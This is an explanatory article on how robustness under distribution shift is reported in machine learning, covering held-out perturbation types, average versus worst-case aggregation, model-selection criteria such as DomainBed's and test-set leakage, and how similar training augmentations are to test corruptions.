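# Reporting robustness under distribution shift: how held-out perturbations and the aggregation metric change conclusions

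## Perturbations, held-out sets and the numbers in a robustness report

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A classifier trained on sharp daylight photographs may later have to work in fog, through a dirty lens or on heavily compressed images, and its accuracy can fall. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain "its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The definition doesn't specify which circumstances to test or how to summarize performance when a system does well in some of them and badly in others. Anyone who reports a robustness result has to decide both, and different choices can change which system ranks best in the same experiments.

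Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, connect distribution shifts with malfunctions in autonomous driving, errors in clinical systems and inappropriate output from language models. They define a shift as a difference between the training and test domains in the joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct label. In a narrower case, P(X) differs but P(Y | X), the relation of label to input, stays the same. For example, fog changes how a photograph of a dog looks, but the correct label is still "dog". Most perturbation tests rely on this narrower case because it lets evaluators alter the inputs and keep the existing labels.

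Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic when it comes from modifying existing images, and natural when the test images are unmodified. Synthetic shifts are convenient for experiments because they are precisely defined and apply to any image. Whether robustness to them carries over to natural shifts has to be tested separately. Speech researchers had test sets of noisy audio by 2000. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave image recognition a standard counterpart with ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of the validation images from the ImageNet object-recognition dataset.

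### Types, severities and clean accuracy

A perturbation type is one kind of change that an evaluator applies to inputs, such as Gaussian noise, blur, a class of adversarial attack, or a rewording of a prompt. Severity is the strength of the change. ImageNet-C has 15 types at five severities each, which makes 75 combinations. Hendrycks and Dietterich sometimes call these 75 corruptions, but there are still only 15 types, because making fog thicker doesn't create a new type. Similarly, a model trained on mild blur and tested on strong blur has to extrapolate to a new severity but not to a new type.

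Some types of perturbation have a natural unit of severity. For rotation it is the angle, and for pixel changes it is often the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, recommend plotting performance against perturbation size. On this robustness curve, a good model's performance declines gradually, while a brittle model's drops steeply after a small change. However, there is no common unit across types. The benchmark's designers decide what counts as "severity 3" for fog and for noise, and one may be much harder than the other.

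At zero severity the curve gives clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unperturbed inputs. This figure belongs beside every perturbed one, and Taori and colleagues show why with two hypothetical models. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second has 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust. Someone choosing between them for use may still prefer the second because it is more accurate on both test sets.

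A model's performance may also drop only slightly because it was poor to begin with, as *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict trajectories, points out. The benchmark therefore scores each model against a naive baseline to measure quality and against the same model trained without the shift to measure stability.

### Random and adversarial perturbations

Some perturbations, such as sensor noise, do not depend on the model. Others are found by searching for the change that most harms a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to the first kind as the probability that the classifier's answer f(c(x)) equals the true label y, averaged over corruptions c drawn from a set and applied to the input x. For adversarial robustness, they replace the average with the minimum over all small changes within a fixed size limit.

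Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes adversarial tests, which check whether any perturbation within a given distance of the input causes a failure, from probabilistic tests, which estimate the share of random perturbations within that distance that do. Suppose three of 1,000 such random perturbations change a classifier's answer. The probabilistic estimate is 99.7%, but the classifier fails the adversarial test. If none of the 1,000 had changed the answer, the adversarial result would still be unknown, because a directed search might find a failing perturbation that the random draws missed.

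Zhao considers worst-case evaluation appropriate for security, where an opponent will look for the failing case, but often unnecessary for large models in benign settings, where keeping the risk of failure below an acceptable level is enough. Brown and colleagues want worst-case tests even when an adversary is unlikely, because the tests may expose vulnerabilities, and they ask evaluators to report both figures. The two positions are partly compatible, since a worst-case search is good at finding faults but gives a poor estimate of how often they will occur.

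Zhao's formula counts a perturbation as harmless when the prediction stays the same, even if the prediction was wrong, so a classifier that keeps giving the same wrong answer gets a full score. Accuracy under perturbation avoids this problem because it compares the prediction with the true label. The word "worst" can also refer to two different minimums. When a perturbation type is a class of attack, the accuracy on it already contains a minimum, because the attacker picks the most damaging change for each input. An evaluator who then reports the lowest accuracy across several types is taking a second minimum.

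### Why the test needs types absent from training

Suppose a developer adds blurred images to the training set and then reports high accuracy on new images with the same type of blur. Brown and colleagues separate generalisation, which is performance on fresh samples from the training distribution, from robustness, which is performance as the data move away from that distribution. Because blur is now part of training, the score measures generalisation. It is useful to a buyer who expects only blur, but it is weak evidence about snow, a cracked lens or a change that nobody anticipated. Such changes are usually the reason for running a robustness test. A held-out perturbation, a type that the developer used neither to train nor to tune the model, stands in for them.

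Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to measure performance on novel corruptions, so they discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions and ask researchers to state clearly whether they have trained on them. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise.

Holding out a perturbation type is harder when nobody has a full inventory of the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observe in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain blur and compression artefacts. A model that scores high on those types may generalise well, or it may have seen the distortions in training. Whether a perturbation type is held out therefore depends on the training set, and the same blurred images can be a proper test for one model but not for another.

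Tuning on a perturbation also counts as exposure to it. A developer who chooses the learning rate, the architecture or the final checkpoint based on accuracy under fog has used fog to build the model, even if the training set contained no foggy images. Brown and colleagues treat any test set used to optimise parameters as training data. They add that a test set given to the developer is no longer unseen and should not be used in future tests.

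*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) is a recent example of this principle. Its test perturbations are a zoom-out and a change in brightness, and a standard augmentation recipe (random alterations of the training images) covers the same ranges of both. The researchers trained one classifier with the full recipe and another without the overlapping operations, and they base their robustness conclusions on the second. They kept similar, generic augmentations such as blur and noise, which they acknowledge may contribute to the robustness they measure.

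### From a score matrix to a headline number

A robustness comparison starts from a score matrix with one row per model or method, one column per perturbation type, and an accuracy in each cell. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) defines the general version, with datasets as columns, and an operator that takes the whole matrix and returns a ranking of the models. One such operator ranks models by the arithmetic mean of their rows, and another ranks them by the lowest entry in each row. Other operators use only the order of the models within each column, ignoring the size of the differences.

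A table in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024) has a row for each combination of training method and training corruption, and a column for each test corruption. In such a table, a cell whose training and test corruptions match is not a held-out score, so the average held-out accuracy must exclude it.

The first step in reducing such a matrix to one number is choosing which types of perturbation to include. A draft ISO standard on statistical tests of neural networks (2025) starts by requiring a specification of the perturbations that a system should withstand in its intended domain, with their intensity and a justification. Benchmark designers may have other aims. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026), which tests models that reason about text in images, started with 18 candidate perturbations and kept five. It discarded candidates that wiped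 out the text altogether and selected partly on how well a perturbation separates one model from another. That is a sensible way to build an informative test, but a perturbation that degrades every model's performance equally may matter a great deal to a user.

The next step is to split the chosen types into training types and held-out types. Even a short list allows many splits, and most studies have to pick a few. Each split requires its own trained models and so produces its own matrix.

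The evaluator also chooses the severity levels. In most matrices, each cell averages over inputs and often over severity levels. Li and colleagues set their five levels so that performance runs from near-perfect down to chance. A test with only the mild levels would give higher accuracies and smaller gaps between models under the same column heading.

Last, the evaluator combines the columns, usually by taking a plain average. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that uniform averaging implicitly treats every test item as equally valuable. The same holds for perturbation types. If a held-out set consists of three kinds of noise and one of fog, noise carries three quarters of the weight. Some benchmarks first rescale each column by its difficulty, which ImageNet-C measures by an older network's errors.

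### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Methods A and B trained on the same types, and the columns are four held-out perturbation types.

| Method (invented data) | Noise | Blur | Fog | JPEG compression | Average held-out accuracy | Worst-perturbation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 80 | 35 | 72.5 | 35 |
| B | 70 | 68 | 66 | 60 | 66 | 60 |

Method A has the higher average, 72.5 to 66, but Method B has the higher minimum, 60 to 35. Switching from the average to the minimum therefore produces a ranking reversal, a change in the order of the methods with no change in the measurements. Without the JPEG column, A's average rises to 85 and its minimum to 80, against 68 and 66 for B, so A is better on both metrics. A paper that tested only noise, blur and fog could truthfully report that A beats B on every held-out perturbation.

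In this table, B has the higher minimum on any held-out set that includes JPEG compression, and A has it on all other sets. The average also depends on how many other perturbation types the set includes. B has the higher average when the set contains JPEG and any one other type (63 to 57.5 with fog, for example), but A has the higher average when it contains JPEG and any two others.

Moving JPEG compression into the training set, unlike deleting a column, would require retraining both methods with compressed images. Every number in the table could then change, including those for noise, blur and fog.

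Which perturbations belong in the held-out set depends on the images the system will receive, which can't be determined from the matrix. If the system will receive uncompressed images from a fixed camera, the JPEG column is irrelevant and A is the better method. If users upload pictures from their phones, a report without that column omits the one condition that would change the decision. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds that robustness claims should stay within the conditions evaluated. By that rule, the three-column result supports a claim about noise, blur and fog, and calling a method "robust" without listing those types overstates the result.

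The appropriate summary depends on the claim. An average estimates expected accuracy if its weights resemble the frequencies of the perturbations in use. Equal weights give JPEG compression a share of 25%. If the other three types stay equally common among themselves, A keeps its lead until the JPEG share reaches 17/42, or about 40%, and beyond that B has the higher expected accuracy. A minimum gives the accuracy that a model reaches on every listed type, which is at least 60% for B but lower for A. If someone can choose the conditions, such as an attacker who compresses every image before sending it, the minimum is the relevant figure, however rare compression is among ordinary users.

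The choice of summary also affects which system passes. A passes and B fails if the requirement is at least 70% on average, but the results reverse if it is at least 50% on every type. The ISO draft asks organisations to set and justify their thresholds before the assessment. Fixing the summary at the same time prevents anyone from choosing it to favour A or B after seeing the results.

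## Rules for deciding which perturbations are held out

To test a model on unseen perturbations, some benchmarks publish a fixed list of test types. Others hold out one domain at a time, a whole family of related types, or only the higher severities of a type used in training. These rules support different claims about robustness, but none of them tests the model on unseen perturbations if the developer has used the held-out ones to tune it.

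### Fixed lists

ImageNet-C uses a fixed list of 15 corruptions in four categories. The noise category contains Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and the blur category contains defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur. The weather category contains snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital category contains contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Because every team tests on the same images, readers can compare scores from different papers, and no team can pick the corruptions that suit its own method. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that the benchmark would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

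In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of the benchmark paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) barred networks from training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. The later version only discourages such training and requires researchers to disclose it. Both versions include four extra types, one for each category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. The early version allowed researchers to train or validate on these, while the later one presents them as validation types. A developer can, for example, compare learning rates on speckle noise and leave the 15 test types unused until the final evaluation.

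The rule exists because training on a perturbation often helps with that perturbation and little else. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not make it robust to other blurs. A network trained on all 15 types could therefore score well and still fail on a sixteenth. A score obtained under the rule measures how well a model handles 15 named types that it did not train on.

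The rule leaves some overlap between training and test perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich save all the test images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a model trained on JPEG artefacts has already seen some of the distortion in every test category. They also permit training on uniform noise, which resembles the noise types in the benchmark but does not necessarily give a model an advantage. In the 2018 version, they fine-tuned a network to make similar predictions on clean images and on copies with uniform noise. Its overall benchmark score got worse, and its robustness to the noise types did not improve.

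A more serious weakness of a fixed list is that it is public and permanent. Researchers keep the methods that score well on it and drop the rest, so the field can adapt to the list even if no single team tunes on it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this kind of benchmarking "contradictory" because researchers observe the supposedly unseen test data many times, but it accepts that they need some way to monitor progress. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluating language technology and found the same concern about repeated use of development and test sets. One remedy in that literature is to keep separate data for tuning.

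A benchmark can also fix the training perturbations by publishing a second list that shares no type with the test list. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) does this for faults in sensor data. Without a shared training list, one team may train on uniform noise and another on something closer to the test types, so a difference in their scores could come from the method or from the training perturbations. A shared list removes this ambiguity, but the resulting ranking holds only for that list. The training and test lists can also contain similar perturbations even when they have no type in common. For example, the early ImageNet-C rules allowed a team to train on speckle noise and then test on three other kinds of noise.

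### One domain or one family at a time

Leave-one-out evaluation holds out each perturbation type in turn. It is common in research on domain generalisation, where a domain is a body of data from one source or in one style. The four domains in PACS, a widely used dataset, are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each has been the test domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that applies this rule to seven image datasets. The same procedure works with perturbation types, such as fog or blur, in place of domains.

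Leave-one-domain-out evaluation estimates how well a training method handles one new domain after learning from all the others. It describes the method rather than a particular network, since each round trains a different network and a developer would deploy none of them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the usual protocol lets researchers choose different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for each test domain. A deployed system uses the same hyperparameters for every domain.

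Holding out a single perturbation type leaves similar types in the training set. If an evaluator holds out only Gaussian noise from ImageNet-C's list, the model can still train on shot noise and impulse noise. To claim that the model handles noise in general without having trained on any, the evaluator needs to hold out all three.

ImageNet-C allows 15 tests if one type is held out at a time, but only four if a whole family is held out. Withholding the blur family leaves 11 types for training, so the score may understate what a developer would get by training on examples from every family. The boundaries between families are also a matter of judgement. ImageNet-C puts brightness under weather and contrast under digital, although both change pixel intensity. Training on the weather family therefore includes a perturbation similar to one of the digital types.

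Yu and colleagues hold out groups of domains but don't group them by similarity. They divide the six domains of DomainNet, a large collection of images in different styles, into three pairs: clipart and infograph, painting and quickdraw, and real and sketch. Quickdraw and sketch are both made up of drawings but are in different pairs, so whenever one is in the test set, the other is in the training set. Holding out two domains at once makes the test broader, but it doesn't guarantee that both are unlike the training data.

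### Stronger settings of a familiar type

An evaluator can also train on the lower severities of a perturbation type and test on the higher ones, which supports a claim about extrapolation within that type.

On Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, accuracy depended mainly on whether the held-out angle lay outside the training range. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left out each angle in turn and trained an ordinary classifier on the other five. Accuracy was between 98.9% and 99.1% on the four middle angles, for which the training set contained both smaller and larger rotations. It was 96.7% at 75 degrees and 95.6% at 0 degrees, so the error rate was more than three times as high at the ends of the range. Accuracy was lowest for upright digits, presumably because no training example was turned by less than 15 degrees. A report that gave only the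 average of 98.0% would have missed the difference between the middle angles and the ends.

The step beyond the training range can also be too small to tell the reader much. In *MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark for defences against several kinds of adversarial attack, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) describe a developer who prepares for pixel changes of Euclidean size up to 0.50 and then faces changes up to 0.51. They want robustness to decline gradually in such cases. A sharp drop would reveal a brittle defence, but a stable score would be weak evidence about attacks of size 1 or 2. The test range also includes all the changes up to 0.50 that the developer had prepared for.

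### Knowledge sets

Dai and colleagues' notation covers all these rules. K is the set of perturbations that can occur at test time. The developer's knowledge set, K_learner, contains the perturbations the learning algorithm may use information about when it selects a model. The developer succeeds if the model's error over K is at most a chosen multiple of the lowest error any model of the same class could reach.

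If the perturbations the developer prepares for are the same as those the attacker uses, the developer has full knowledge and can optimise directly for the test. With partial knowledge, the two sets overlap but differ. For example, an attacker may use any change that leaves an image recognisable to people, while the developer knows only some of those changes. With no knowledge, the sets do not overlap, as when a developer prepares for imperceptible pixel changes and the attacker uses visible patches. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classification, because attackers will invent new methods but can still use the old ones.

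Under partial knowledge, an average over K mixes familiar and unfamiliar perturbations. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on two attacks it was trained against and 50% on two others (invented figures). The average over K is 70%, but the average held-out accuracy is 50%. The average over K can be useful because real attackers may use all four attacks, but only the held-out average measures performance on unfamiliar perturbations.

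K_learner includes any perturbation used to tune the model, even if the model was never trained on it. If a developer trains only on clean images but chooses the learning rate with the highest mean accuracy over ImageNet-C's 15 perturbation types, all 15 belong to K_learner and none is held out. If the developer had looked only at accuracy under fog, fog would belong to K_learner and the other 14 types would still be held out.

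The three categories are coarse. Under the framework, changes up to 0.50 and changes up to 0.51 are different perturbations, so a developer who trained on the first and was tested only on the second would formally have no knowledge of the test. A report should list the types and severities of the perturbations used in training and testing, as well as the category.

### DomainBed's three ways of selecting a model

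Developers must choose hyperparameters and a stopping point, but accuracy on the training data is a poor guide to accuracy on a new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain-generalisation algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies how to make this choice. They found that many earlier papers did not explain how they made it, so researchers may have tuned on the test data. Their benchmark, DomainBed, compares three selection criteria.

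*Training-domain validation* holds out part of each training domain and selects the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out data. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* holds out each training domain in turn, trains on the others, and averages the accuracies on the held-out domains. The researcher then retrains on all the training domains with the hyperparameters that gave the highest average. This method assumes that the training and test domains come from a common distribution over domains. *Test-domain validation*, also called oracle selection, selects the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test domain.

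If a model is trained on noise and blur and tested on fog, training-domain validation uses new noisy and blurred images. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains on noise and validates on blur, then does the reverse. Oracle selection validates on foggy images.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark, but they include it with two restrictions. They evaluate each algorithm on the test domain only 20 times, once for each hyperparameter setting, and they train for a fixed number of steps. Without the fixed number of steps, a researcher could check 20 checkpoints for each of the 20 settings and choose the best of 400 candidates.

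The DomainBed experiments compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and trained 45,900 networks, including three complete repetitions of the random choices. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises error on the pooled training data. The other algorithms add a mechanism meant to help with new domains. For example, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain, while CORAL and MMD make the distributions of features more similar across domains. The table gives average accuracies, in per cent, for these four algorithms.

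| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average under any criterion. ERM also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for four of the datasets, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning explain much of this. They say the result does not refute earlier work, since the competing methods might benefit from the same improvements.

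A later method, SWAD, has a clearer advantage over ERM. It seeks solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss. In a five-dataset comparison that Yu and colleagues compiled from published results, SWAD averages 72.9% and ERM 69.6%. When they ran both methods themselves under a stricter protocol, SWAD led by 69.0% to 65.7% with one pretrained network and by 73.8% to 71.8% with another. The 2020 finding is still a good reason to include a well-tuned ERM baseline, but it is no longer true in general that nothing does better.

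Changing the selection criterion reverses the ranking of ERM and IRM. ERM leads by 1.0 point under training-domain validation, and IRM leads by 0.3 points under oracle selection, which lets the researcher select on the test domain. The reversal comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. IRM's accuracy on that dataset rises from 51.8% under training-domain validation to 70.2% under oracle selection. Without Colored MNIST, ERM would also lead under oracle selection, by about 70.7% to 69%.

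If a researcher tuned IRM on the test domains and compared it with ERM tuned by training-domain validation, IRM would appear 2.2 points better, although its advantage is never more than 0.3 points when both methods use the same criterion. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against this comparison and ask researchers to clearly label results tuned on the test domains as oracle results.

### What tuning on the test perturbations adds

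Selecting on test data raises a score in two ways, through luck and through a real fit to the perturbation. Suppose 20 hyperparameter settings have the same true accuracy, and their measured accuracies have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest measurement will on average be about 0.9 points above the true value by luck alone. But some settings do work better in fog, and the developer finds them by testing on foggy images.

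Testing the chosen model on new foggy images gives a fair estimate of its accuracy in fog, because the score no longer includes the luck of selection. Fog is still not a held-out perturbation, though, because the model was chosen for how well it handles fog. For DomainBed's oracle results, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models on 20% of each test domain's images and reported accuracy on the other 80%. ERM still scored 1.9 points higher on average than it did with training-domain validation. The difference ranged from a gain of 6.5 points on Colored MNIST to a loss of 0.4 on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles. Oracle selection can lower a score because its limit of 20 evaluations on test-domain images also rules out choosing a better checkpoint during training.

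Yu and colleagues measured the leak as the highest test accuracy of any hyperparameter setting minus the test accuracy of the setting chosen on training-domain validation data. They split DomainNet and NICO++, a dataset of photographs with different backgrounds, each into two groups of three domains, then trained on one group and tested on the other. When they chose the best setting separately for each test domain, the average gain was 0.82 and 0.07 points for the two DomainNet groups and 1.26 and 0.49 points for the two NICO++ groups. When they chose one setting for all three test domains, the gains fell to 0.53, 0.04, 0.72 and 0.10 points, in the same order.

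These gains are below one point, but so are most of the differences between algorithms in DomainBed. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each model on several domains because it is harder to find one setting that fits them all. This reduces the leak but does not remove it. They also point out that researchers can leak information before the official search begins, by using earlier test results to narrow the range of hyperparameters. A paper can then follow the validation rule and still benefit from knowledge of the test domains.

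The leak can be much larger when the test data differ from the training data in a way that rewards an otherwise poor model. Srinivasan (2026), in *What Does LOL Measure?*, examined benchmarks for brightening dark photographs. These benchmarks compare a model's output with a well-lit reference image using the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where higher is better. In one benchmark, LOLv2-Real, the test references are 14% darker than the training references.

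Srinivasan trained a small network from scratch, held out 50 training pairs for validation, and scored the network every 1,000 steps. In two runs on LOLv2-Real, the checkpoints with the best validation scores came at 10,000 and 11,000 steps. Selecting on the test set instead led to the 2,000-step checkpoint both times and raised the test score by 0.92 and 2.03 dB. At 2,000 steps, the validation score was about 3 dB below the best, but the network was still producing dark images, which happened to suit the darker test references. On LOL-v1, an older benchmark where validation and test scores moved together, selecting on the test set added only 0.08 to 0.16 dB across three runs.

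LOL-v1 has 15 test images and LOLv2-Real has 100, so we would expect the opposite pattern if luck on a small test set were the cause. The experiment covers one architecture and five runs, and the shift is in the reference images rather than in a perturbation type. The experiment shows how a stopping point can carry information about the test set, but not how often this happens. Srinivasan also cites earlier evidence that large classification benchmarks are fairly resistant to reuse. That evidence is less reassuring for robustness tests, whose test data deliberately differ from the training data.

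Settings applied after training can have the same effect. HVI-CIDNet, one of the methods Srinivasan audited, came with an evaluation script that multiplied the brightness of its outputs by 0.80 on LOLv2-Real. This was the best value on the test images, whereas the best value on the training images was 1.02. Without the adjustment, the method's score fell from 23.89 to 20.56 dB and a competitor, IAT, ranked first. Srinivasan does not know how the developers chose the factor. The public training configurations of both methods also select checkpoints on the test images, so the comparison is not fully held out even without the adjustment.

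### Pretraining as a source of knowledge

Pretraining can give a model knowledge of the test domain. Using networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning the whole network on the training domains with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave higher average accuracy (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, it did slightly better when photographs were the test domain (97.7% against 97.4%) but far worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). Yu and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy on photograph-like domains comes from ImageNet rather than from the training domains.

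They also discuss another possible explanation for this evidence, that fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features. When they replaced the labelled pretraining with pretraining on unlabelled images, full fine-tuning did better again on Office-Home. They recommend this kind of pretraining, or none, for comparing algorithms.

RSC, a method related to dropout, then rose from seventh to second among the algorithms, and Fishr, a method for learning features that work similarly across domains, fell from third to eighth with the same network architecture. The new protocol also used pairs of test domains on two of the five datasets, so pretraining may not explain the whole change in ranking. The pretrained model's accuracy on photographs is still useful to a developer who will deploy that model, but it is weak evidence that the training method itself generalises to new domains.

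### Choosing without the test perturbations

Researchers can tune on separate types instead of the test types, as ImageNet-C's four validation types allow. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) provide some support for this in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and evaluated them on 172 pairs of training and shifted test datasets. A network's accuracy on other shifted datasets best predicted its accuracy on a new one, and added information beyond its accuracy on the original distribution. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images was much closer to accuracy on the original distribution and added little. Synthetic validation types may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a model for natural shifts.

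DomainBed's results seem to suggest the opposite, since ERM did worse when selected by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation (63.8%) than by training-domain validation (67.0%). Most of that difference again comes from Colored MNIST, and the averages on the other six datasets are about 68.7% and 69.5%. Cross-validation also scores models trained on one domain fewer than the final model, whereas Wenzel and colleagues tested the same network on both the known and the new shifts. A developer with enough perturbation types can also test a single network this way by dividing them into training, validation and test types.

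In some applications, nobody has labelled data from the conditions of use. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) considers models that physicists adapt to a new set of measurements. The analysis has to find the energy spectrum of those measurements, so the physicists cannot use the spectrum to decide how strongly to adapt the model. They can instead choose the model whose predictions change least under harmless perturbations of the input. The paper finds that this can favour a confidently biased model, because its wrong predictions are perfectly stable.

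## How similar the held-out perturbations are to the training ones

A developer can keep every test perturbation out of training and still train on something that looks almost the same. ImageNet-C's rule against training on its test types excludes perturbations by name, so it allows a differently named perturbation that produces similar images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show this problem for motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, each with a different kind of augmentation that overlaid randomly altered copies of a photograph. None of the augmentations used motion blur, but classifiers trained with geometric alterations, such as sideways shifts, did clearly better on motion-blurred images than a classifier trained on clean images.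 Colour alterations brought no gain. Mintun and colleagues point out that overlaid, shifted copies of a photograph look like a blurred photograph.

### A distance between perturbations

To measure this kind of similarity, Mintun and colleagues take an image classifier trained with only standard augmentation and read off its last hidden layer, which turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x). They describe a transformation t by applying it to a sample of images and averaging the change in those numbers:

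f(t) = average over images x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

Two transformations are similar if the Euclidean distance between their f vectors is small. Overlaid shifts and motion blur can therefore be similar even though the programs that produce them have nothing in common.

An augmentation scheme produces many transformations, so there are several ways to measure its distance from a test corruption. The obvious measure, the distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption, predicts error poorly. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise fell, the distance between the averages grew in proportion, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. They expected this because networks can often memorise rare training examples.

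They therefore use the distance from the average corruption to the single closest augmentation in a large sample A, and call it the minimal sample distance:

MSD = minimum over a in A of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

Here c stands for random draws of the corruption at a given severity. The measure is small if even a few training images resemble the test corruption.

To test how well the distance predicts error, Mintun and colleagues used every possible subset of nine simple transformations, five geometric and four of colour, as an augmentation scheme, giving 512 schemes. For each scheme, they sampled 100,000 augmentations to compute the distance, trained a network with the scheme, and measured its error on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The Spearman rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 when both put the schemes in the same order, was above 0.6 for 12 of the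 15 corruptions. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. Computing the features with a different network architecture gave similar results, though the correlation for brightness fell to 0.08. They suggest that brightness varies so much from one image to the next that an average over images represents it poorly.

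Adding a transformation to a scheme changed its distance from some perturbations much more than from others, which suggests that schemes with more transformations don't simply do better on everything. Adding solarisation, which can insert bright pixels, brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise but hardly changed its distance from motion blur. Adding sideways shifts had the opposite effect, bringing the scheme much closer to motion blur but hardly changing its distance from impulse noise.

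A further experiment shows that a network needs only a few training alterations similar to the test corruptions. AugMix, an augmentation method that combines chains of simple transformations, normally generates about five million different alterations during training. Reusing about 1,000 of them, chosen at random, gave the same error on CIFAR-10-C. Training with only the 100 or so alterations closest to the test corruptions gave slightly higher accuracy than the full method, by up to about 1%. Training on the most dissimilar alterations lowered accuracy by about 5%. Training augmentations can therefore be mostly unlike the test set and still include the few alterations that matter. To judge whether a test type is new, an evaluator should look at the closest training perturbation, because the average one is a poor guide.

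### A second benchmark, far from the first

If similarity explains part of the gains on ImageNet-C, those gains should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built two benchmarks, ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar. They started with 30 new corruptions at ten severities each, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online. They then sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions at five severities.

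Very severe corruptions tend to be far from all others, so choosing by distance alone would have favoured the hardest images. To prevent this, they admitted a candidate set of corruptions only if a network trained with standard augmentation had an average error on it within one percentage point of its error on the original benchmark. For each candidate set, they measured the distance from every new corruption to the nearest one in the original benchmark and averaged these distances. The final benchmark consists of the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

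The ImageNet version includes checkerboard masks, single-frequency noise, sparkles and the distortion of light through rippling water. The table gives error rates in per cent. The last two columns show the baseline's error minus each method's error. The baseline is a network with standard augmentation only.

| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change | Gain over baseline, ImageNet-C | Gain over baseline, ImageNet-C-bar |
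|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | +4.4 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

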